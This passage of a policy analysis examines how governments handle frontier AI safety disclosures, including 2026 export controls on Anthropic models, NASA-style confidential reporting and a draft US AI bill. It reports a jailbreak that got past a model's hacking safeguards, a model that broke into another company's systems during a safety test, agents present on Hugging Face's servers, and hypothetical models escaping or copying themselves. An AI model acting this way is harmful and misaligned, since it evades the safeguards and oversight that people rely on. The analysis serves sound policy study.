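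The legal maximum is $374,474 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, and Justice Department prosecutors decide separately whether to bring charges.

Most disclosures end in a warning letter or no action, and the bureau has said that about 3 per cent lead to a civil penalty. In April 2023 it began treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor when setting penalties, and it offered future credit to companies that report violations by others. Disclosures of potentially serious violations rose almost 80 per cent in fiscal year 2023, and tips from industry rose by about a third. The new policy may explain part of these increases, but new restrictions on Russia and China had also given companies many more rules to follow.

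Two cases show how wide the gap in penalties can be. Seagate sold Huawei about $1.1 billion of hard drives without a licence and did not disclose the sales. In 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million, about 27 per cent of the value of the goods. GlobalFoundries reported that it had shipped $17.1 million of chip wafers to a blacklisted Chinese firm, and in 2024 it paid $500,000, about 3 per cent. Self-disclosure accounts for only some of the difference. GlobalFoundries blamed a data-entry error, whereas Seagate kept selling to Huawei after its competitors had stopped.

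The formula would need changing for AI, because a $20 subscription could give a spy access to a dangerous model. A larger problem is that the scheme rewards companies for admitting they broke a rule. A developer that finds a weakness in its safeguards usually hasn't broken one, so it has no penalty to reduce. It may still lose the right to sell its model, as Anthropic did in June.

### What officials knew before June

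When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it first gave the model to 12 partners, all American technology or financial firms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then added about 40 more American software companies in consultation with the security agencies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. No published rule required this process, but it closely resembled export licensing because the developer named the users and officials decided whether they were acceptable.

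Anthropic then informed officials that it had added about 50 more organisations, including the telecommunications company. According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, this damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the next model was released. The White House told Axios that it had threatened such controls over the telecommunications company's access. A person close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had revoked the access without any threat.

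On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI (the British government's AI testing body) and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic said publicly at launch that someone probably would.

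Accounts of the government's response to the release plan differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had given notice of the date several times and that officials did not object. Two days later Anthropic went further and said it had received explicit approval. Neither side has published a document that settles the matter. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) adds that officials had told Anthropic the release would be the first test of the June order. But the order was only a week old, and the agencies had not yet written the framework it called for.

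### The controls of 12 June

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called officials.

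At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties. The restriction included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

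Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. It warns that businesses that have built the models into their own software might also have to control which employees can access them. A licence requirement sent to one developer could therefore burden thousands of companies that had not seen the letter.

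The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security thought the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It also thought the breadth of the order was unprecedented, since "is informed" letters normally concern specific customers. The department's later letter supports the view that the Act was the authority, because it uses the language of the export regulations. It said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer, including deemed export", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Those regulations also allow individual letters where an item might reach foreign military intelligence services, which was one of Washington's stated worries.

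The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He argued that Congress had not designed these powers for systems that the public uses over the internet, and that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. No court ruled on the question before the department withdrew the controls.

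The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the workaround was. Fox Business reports that officials believed it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask.

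Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything the government has published, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome. On these facts, the technique justified an urgent fix but hardly a worldwide shutdown. The government may have had other evidence it could not publish. Outsiders cannot tell, which is a drawback of the export licence model even when officials are right.

### How the controls ended

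Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often.

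Under the terms of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

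Anthropic's own list went further, promising the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and its reports on attackers before publication. The company described these commitments as partly a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing. They amount to a confidential disclosure channel backed by the threat of another letter.

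If Anthropic reports a jailbreak while no licence requirement is in force, the report's legal protection is less clear than that of an ordinary licence application. Section 4820(h) covers information that officials obtain in the course of operations under the export statute, and a person requesting the report could argue that it falls outside that clause. The government would then have to rely on Exemption 4 or, for hazardous detail, on classification. A letter that sets reporting terms could avoid the problem by stating which law the reports come under.

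### The release of GPT-5.6

The new policy affected OpenAI before the controls on Anthropic had ended. OpenAI had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI launched the models publicly the next day.

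OpenAI agreed to a request that it could in principle have refused, since there was no known letter, licence requirement or published legal basis behind it. But two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's models offline in an afternoon, and OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public. Reuters' report in The Express Tribune notes criticism that the choice of "trusted" companies was unfair and opaque. Companies on the list could use the model to search for flaws before their competitors had access to it.

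### Did candour bring on the restrictions?

For Anthropic, the immediate cause was Amazon's report. Officials had not objected to Anthropic's notices of the release date, and the pre-launch testing had not led them to stop the release. The reconstructions by Fortune and Axios do not describe Anthropic passing Amazon's finding to officials before Jassy did. If Anthropic had done so, and had included the evidence that weaker models could do the same, officials might have first heard the problem described as modest. The episode gives developers a reason to report early, because someone else may report first.

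Earlier, Anthropic's own disclosure of the 50 extra organisations had helped to turn the security agencies against it. However, they seem to have been angry because the company told them only after expanding an approved list. An exporter that shipped to unapproved buyers and mentioned it later would expect a worse reception. Anthropic had no licence to breach, but it had let officials act as though one existed.

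Anthropic had also been unusually open with the public about the danger. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the security researcher Peter Girnus's argument that a company that keeps calling its product "a munition" should expect a government to believe it. An administration official told Axios that the government left other developers alone because their models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Officials had tested Mythos themselves, so they did not depend on Anthropic's publicity. Still, a developer reading these remarks might describe its next model more modestly.

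OpenAI's case is better evidence that disclosure leads to restriction. OpenAI previewed its model to the government, which then asked it to hold back the release. But Anthropic's experience had made it risky to release such a model without a preview. OpenAI's public launch came 13 days late, compared with 18 days of controls for Anthropic, and OpenAI never had to withdraw a product that customers were using. Two cases are too few to establish which approach usually does a company less harm, especially since the two companies were on very different terms with the administration.

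### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. It calls this a "de facto licensing system" that Congress never authorised. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. Its main fear is that a president could abuse this power, for example by secretly giving one party's campaign early access to a new model, or by holding back a developer while letting through a competitor in which his family had invested.

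The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. It made the more practical argument that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

Pressure can make a voluntary system compulsory without a formal order. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy points out that a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by taking part, because the government's benchmark is classified. Participation also gives the developer a say in which partners get early access. Reddy thinks that, after what happened to Anthropic, developers are unlikely to decline and leave the framework irrelevant.

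The government defends its action by saying that Anthropic left it no choice. Fortune (2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, a presidential adviser, who said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration acted reluctantly, and he denied any connection with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Other officials accused the company of recklessness. People close to Anthropic replied that it never refused to fix anything, and that officials set a deadline on the first call but gave no details. Officials can also point out that they lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and that the June order rules out compulsory licensing under its framework.

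That last argument is weak in practice. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could harden its own systems. Developers of those few models now effectively need permission. The argument that the government needs some emergency power is stronger, and even Anthropic accepts it. Its 12 June statement supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process.

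In some ways a developer is worse off under this arrangement than an ordinary exporter. The exporter has a form to fill in, a 90-day timetable, a statement of reasons (however partial) and a clear secrecy clause. OpenAI had none of these when it waited for permission to release GPT-5.6. The government's framework might supply some of them, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had not published it.

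The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Just Security suggested in June that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. Officials could disclose this much and still keep the prompts and exploit code secret. Other developers would then know what to fix, and the restricted company would know how to get the restriction lifted.

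## Voluntary sharing shielded from regulatory use

Officials who regulate mergers, drugs and exports can all use a company's filing against it. Supporters of shielded voluntary sharing, which would forbid such use, think the threat of it leads companies to withhold the information governments most need.

Advocates of shielded sharing argue that compulsory reporting can capture only so much. A statute can require a developer to report the theft of its weights, because lawmakers can describe that event in advance, but it cannot easily require a report on a strange test result whose meaning the developer's own researchers dispute. Such a result usually breaks no law, and outsiders would never know if the company dropped the matter. If the recipient of a report can fine the company or delay its next release, the company's lawyers will want to settle what the result means before anyone outside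 hears of it. They have less reason to wait if the report goes to a body with no power over the company. That body can also compare results that rival developers would not show each other.

### How pilots report to NASA

Aviation has the best-known scheme of this kind. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

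The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues pilots' licences and can suspend them, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots and controllers were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could end their careers, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over licences, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and has received more than two million reports.

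A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes names and other identifying details and returns the part of the form that contained them, stamped with the date, so that only the reporter can prove who filed. If the report describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. The anonymous version goes into a public database, and NASA describes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter.

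An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action. Accidents and crimes are outside the programme, and NASA passes reports of them to investigators with the names attached. The FAA may also learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from radar. It can then record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

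- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence or qualifications.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in another case during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Pilots often call this immunity, but the protection is narrower than that. It works partly because the FAA has other ways of catching violations. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that radar may have recorded it, so filing a report is an easy precaution against a penalty. A developer whose model misbehaves in an internal test has much less reason to expect discovery, so a promise to waive the penalty gives it less incentive to report.

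Anonymity would also be harder to provide. A report about a pilot misreading a chart could have come from thousands of people, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A few technical details might identify the company involved. The body receiving AI reports would have to publish only general lessons, or wait until several developers had reported the same problem.

The aviation scheme mainly protects individuals. The closest counterpart to a pilot is an engineer at OpenAI, who may fear the employer more than the regulator. A channel for engineers would need rules against dismissal and contracts that forbid them to speak. A channel for companies has to deal with fines, lawsuits and lost sales, as American cybersecurity law tries to do.

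### The 2015 cyber law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to give the government "cyber threat indicators". These include signs of an attack, ways of defeating a security control and flaws in software. (The Act shares its initials with the federal agency CISA, which receives many of the reports.)

The Act's text, as published by GovInfo, bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or what it does to meet mandatory standards. The ban expressly covers enforcement actions. Because it refers to "lawful" activities, it may not protect a company whose report reveals that it broke the law. Officials may also use what they learn to inform general cybersecurity rules and to prosecute crimes listed in the Act.

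The Act also requires courts to dismiss a private lawsuit over the sharing of an indicator if the company followed the Act's procedures. Shared indicators are exempt from FOIA, and a company does not lose legal privilege by sharing them, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.

Other reporting duties remain in force, so a developer could not avoid California's incident rules by sending the same facts to the federal government as a threat indicator. The Act also does not let an agency demand information or make a government contract conditional on sharing it. Sharing under the Act is therefore more strictly voluntary than Anthropic's reporting of malicious activity, which the company promised in order to get June's export controls lifted.

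The Act would cover only some of what frontier developers know. A flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in an operating system almost certainly counts as an indicator. A test showing that the model can find such flaws probably does not, and an account of a model deceiving its testers fits the definition even less.

Companies also cannot be sure that the Act will be in force when they need it. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until the end of January. It then lapsed again for several days before Congress extended it to September 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that this makes it hard for companies to plan how to share information. The Act now expires on 11 December 2026. Information shared while the Act was in force keeps its protection afterwards, but a company that reports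 during a lapse cannot count on protection.

On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House included a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) traces the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech. He objects mainly to the agency CISA's past work on disinformation. Companies could therefore lose the Act's protection over a dispute that has little to do with sharing threat indicators.

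### Testing agreements in Washington and London

Governments already run a voluntary channel for frontier models through their testing bodies. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, developers promised government testers access to their models. The British government later signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covering wider cooperation, including work with UK AISI.

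A memorandum of this kind mostly records what the two sides intend to do, and Britain's memorandum with OpenAI states that it is not legally binding. A developer can therefore stop cooperating without breaking the law, but it would also have trouble suing if officials used its information in a way it had not expected.

Neither testing body can fine a developer or block a release. The British government said from the start that UK AISI was not a regulator and would not decide regulation. Both bodies therefore resemble NASA in the aviation scheme, but the American one resembles it less because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued June's export controls. The FAA and NASA are separate agencies with separate heads, whereas the Commerce Secretary oversees both the testers and the officials who can restrict a model.

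Developers have shared a good deal under these arrangements. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models trained without the usual refusals, and its internal policy guidance. Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of the filters it uses to block dangerous requests. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user, and combined them into an attack that took control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

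These accounts are the best evidence for shielded sharing in AI so far. A company would be unlikely to let a prosecutor test a model with its safeguards removed. But the developers chose which results to describe, and they wrote about faults they had already fixed. The accounts also cannot show what the developers withheld from the testers.

Ownership of the results is less settled than access to the models. The 2024 announcement did not say who would own the results. In practice, developers and the government bodies have shared control. The American and British bodies gave developers their findings before release, and late in 2024 they jointly published reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Ownership matters in the United States because Exemption 4 may not cover results that government staff produce themselves.

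The cooperative research and development agreement, an existing form of contract in American law, could help. It lets a federal laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the participating company. CAISI used such agreements for its consortium of companies and universities. The protection would suit measurements of a model's capabilities better than an account of why its safeguards failed, because such an account may not count as commercial information.

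### The terms of Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary channel, which is closer to the intelligence agencies. It applies to "covered frontier models", which are those the National Security Agency has judged, using classified benchmarks, to have crossed a threshold of hacking ability. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

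The White House order told agencies to design a framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model in development qualifies as a covered model, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners". When government access has to start depends on who counts as a partner, so a developer needs to know whether the term includes, say, a contractor that tests the model before anyone else gets it.

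The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Insider risk is the danger that a person with legitimate access will steal or misuse something. Naming it is sensible because an official who can run a covered model could use it to break into systems without copying any files. The order also mentions "use" requirements, which could mean a promise not to regulate a developer on the basis of what officials learn, or a limit on what staff may do with the model. The order leaves that choice to the framework.

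Section 2 also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry. The clearinghouse would check reported software flaws, decide which are most urgent and help distribute repairs. This resembles NASA's role in passing on warnings, and it would give a developer one place to report thousands of flaws that affect many owners.

Enforcement is the weak point, because the order states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer therefore could not sue under it if officials broke a promise of confidentiality. The framework might add binding contracts, but the administration missed the deadline for it, which Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* put at 1 August. A developer that gives early access before seeing the framework's terms relies mainly on officials' goodwill and general secrecy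 laws.

### Keeping sharing apart from reporting

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that governments should distinguish information sharing from incident reporting.

The Forum describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives. A developer might brief officials on a new ability or on early results from its testers, before any harm has happened. Incident reporting, which the law can compel, begins with an event that meets a legal definition, and the information mostly goes from the company to an authority. The Forum does not oppose compulsory reports, but it wants narrow definitions, with near misses and ambiguous warning signs left to voluntary channels.

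It warns in particular against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. If a developer describes an odd result at a meeting and an official replies that the company now has 15 days to file an incident report, the developer will say less at the next meeting. The Forum writes that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

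That is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it, and the Forum's own members would face the penalties. A narrow definition also has a drawback, because under the Forum's division of labour the government learns of an event just outside the definition only if the company chooses to share it. California's definition, for example, excluded the Hugging Face hack.

In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information with each other about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or defending their own systems. This is a use restriction set by private agreement, and it guards against competitors, rather than regulators, exploiting the information.

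The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" without saying how many or what they were. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described one known use in April 2026, when members were exchanging information about Chinese companies that collect the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. All the members had a commercial interest in stopping that. It is harder to know how readily a member would tell its rivals that its own safeguards had failed. The Forum is considering extending the scheme to governments, in which case a statute could supply protection that a contract between companies cannot.

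### The draft Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) (2026), would establish CAISI in law and add a new section 5304 to an existing AI statute. Subsection (d) would protect information that a "covered entity" provides to CAISI under the subsection listing CAISI's duties. Covered entities include companies and nonprofits able to develop or evaluate advanced AI.

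The draft expressly puts the information under Exemption 3 and bars anyone from making it public without the company's consent. It also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information to regulate the activity it concerns.

The ban goes further than the cyber law in some respects. It is not limited to lawful activities, and it has no exception for writing general rules or for emergencies. If a developer volunteered that its model had begun copying itself to outside computers, officials would apparently have to find the same facts elsewhere before they could order the developer to do anything. The ban is less clear than the cyber law about enforcement actions, which it does not mention, so a prosecutor could argue that punishing a past offence is different from regulating an activity. The draft also gives developers no protection from private lawsuits over what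 they share.

Section 111 of the same draft would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Center within 15 days, and to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model and any failure of its "risk-mitigation measures". None of these requires an injury, so the Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified if the model was large enough. Large developers could also report confidentially on risks from internal use, but the draft sets no deadline for those reports and does not clearly require them.

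A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. Concealing an incident for a year could lead to a penalty of up to $365 million, far more than under California's law. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and those who did could sue for the penalties themselves. If licensed auditors found problems, the Center would also refer them to the US Attorney General for enforcement.

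Under the draft, developers would voluntarily share information with an office that also receives compulsory reports and helps start prosecutions. In aviation, NASA does not combine these roles, though it does pass on reports of accidents and crimes. Lawmakers could still make the combination work by stating exactly which information belongs to which channel, but the draft is unclear on this.

Subsection (d) protects only information provided "pursuant to subsection (c)", which lists the Center's duties. Incident reports come under section 111, so on the most natural reading the ban on regulatory use does not apply to them, and prosecutors may rely on them. The FOIA exemption would not apply to them either. Section 111 calls the channel confidential and limits access to staff who need to know, but it creates no exemption of its own. A developer's account of how its safeguards failed would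 then depend on Exemption 4, which protects such accounts poorly. The developer would have to make its most damaging report with less protection from disclosure than it gets for a voluntary briefing.

A broader reading would put subsections (c) and (d) in conflict. The duties in subsection (c) include receiving audit results and referring them for enforcement, but subsection (d) would forbid that use if the results count as protected information. A court would probably avoid that outcome, but developers couldn't be sure until one ruled.

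A developer might use both channels for the same event, briefing the Center informally the day after a model escapes its test environment and filing the compulsory report two weeks later. If officials then sued, the company could argue that they had built the case on the protected briefing. The aviation rule partly addresses this problem by excluding accidents and crimes and by letting the FAA act on evidence from other sources. Congress could adopt a similar rule letting officials use any fact that a compulsory report contains or that they obtain independently, even if the company volunteered it first. Without that rule, a developer might volunteer its most damaging facts to prevent the government from using them.

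Two other changes would easily improve the draft. Incident reports need their own Exemption 3 clause, which would keep them secret without granting immunity. The draft also needs to preserve protection for information that companies have already shared, because Section 5304, including subsection (d), would end three years after enactment. Otherwise, a developer that shared a training method in the second year would have reason to doubt that the method would still be protected in the fourth.

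The states' right to receive reports partly compensates them for losing power. The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, also for three years, but not laws on what happens once a model is in use. California might then depend on the federal channel to learn of an incident during training. Sharing reports with the states would avoid the problem found in merger law, where federal officials cannot pass filings to the states. It would also put the reports in as many as fifty more offices, each able to sue the company that wrote them.

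None of this is law. Obernolte released the 269-page draft for public comment on 4 June, before any formal introduction (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Later that month the House Science Committee advanced his separate bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). On 23 July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier developers that draws on the larger draft. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure. The bill includes incident reports, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

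House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography before they told the public. No AI-specific statute protected them, and they had no clear duty to report. California requires developers to report certain incidents, but this discovery didn't qualify because nobody had been hurt and no model had escaped.

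The companies had good reasons to share their findings with the government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no single software maker can repair them. According to Anthropic's joint statement with OpenAI, the remedy is to move to the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Only governments can push thousands of organisations to do that at once. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the National Security Agency publicly urged a faster move on 2 December, and that the companies confirmed three days later that their discoveries had prompted the warning. They also brought their own changeover forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

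The case supports part of the argument for voluntary sharing. The companies reported something that no form covered, and officials had time to prepare a warning before the methods became public. The government also learned that two companies had separately found weaknesses of this kind, which they might not have told each other. That helps in judging how soon a third developer, perhaps in another country, could do the same. According to the joint statement, "American labs are not the only research labs".

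The public handling was less impressive. Caputo and colleagues describe a week of conflicting warnings before officials and the companies coordinated their statements. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they have withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long they waited.

The case is weak evidence that developers need protection from regulators. The companies' models had found a fault in other people's mathematics, which reflected well on the models. The companies needed secrecy for the methods and a government able to act on them. They had little reason to fear a fine, although after June they may have feared that officials would restrict the models that made the discoveries. A company's admission that its own model had escaped, unnoticed by anyone outside, would be a harder test of whether a shield makes developers speak.

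## Publication as the rule and secrecy as the exception

The merger, drug, export and voluntary schemes all keep information confidential by default and allow exceptions. Supporters of publication would instead make safety information public unless the company or agency holding it could give a reason for withholding a particular item, such as a working exploit or a training method.

The best argument for publication by default is that the people at risk often have no other way to protect themselves. Hugging Face did not choose to have OpenAI's agents on its servers. If the file is secret, people in that position cannot judge the danger or tell whether the regulator is doing its job. They also cannot argue well for opening the file, because they don't know what is in it. The developer does know, so it is better placed to explain what harm each disclosure would do.

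Outsiders can also find what a regulator's small staff would miss. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over federal secrecy about AI, cites the response to the Hugging Face hack. About six weeks after the hack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Other companies could then look for the same faults in their own systems.

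In a similar case that summer involving faulty test environments, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The contractor that ran the test compared the cause to a misconfiguration Anthropic had made public a week earlier. A confidential alert might also have warned Meta, but only if officials had known who else was likely to have the problem.

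Companies do not publish enough of this information voluntarily. When California's SB 53 was about to take effect, CalMatters reported on a Stanford group's study of openness at 13 AI companies. The group found that only three regularly reported incidents and that its transparency scores had fallen on average over the previous year.

### Who decides what to black out

Even a law that requires publication has to allow some redactions, and it matters a lot who controls them. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois that would make developers publish their safety protocols. Each bill let developers remove whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets, and none set up a procedure for anyone, including officials, to contest a redaction.

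This gap is large because the legal definition of a trade secret can cover test procedures, knowledge of what does not work and even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability. Hattingh imagines a new safety test so simple that a competitor could copy it after hearing the basic idea. The developer could lawfully black out the whole procedure, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. A company could also make a doubtful trade secret claim to hide something merely embarrassing, since courts usually decide what counts as a trade secret only when someone sues.

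California enacted SB 53 two weeks after the article appeared. The Act lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as those same concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's amended act largely follows California's wording.

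These clauses are a little better than Hattingh feared. An unnecessary redaction would breach the California Act, and under the five-year rule the original should still exist if the Attorney General subpoenas it. But no official has to check redactions, and the Attorney General would need a reason to suspect a particular one. Illinois's compulsory audits could help, because an auditor may see the original, though Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to rule on trade secrets.

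Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. However, the AI Office receives the full Model Report, so an official can compare it with the published summary without first opening an investigation.

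Hattingh proposes two changes to the state laws. Developers could not redact a trade secret that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, although they could still withhold details for security reasons. They would also send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side. A California environmental statute similarly excludes some health and safety data from trade secrecy, and a proposed federal law on AI liability would let companies seeking its protection redact only secrets unrelated to safety.

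The article also warns that generous redaction rights now could make later disclosure laws harder to defend. Under *Monsanto*, a company can claim compensation if the government breaks a promise of secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients, even though no official had promised Philip Morris secrecy. The company had, however, long been able to keep its recipes secret. A developer that had redacted its test methods for ten years could make a similar argument.

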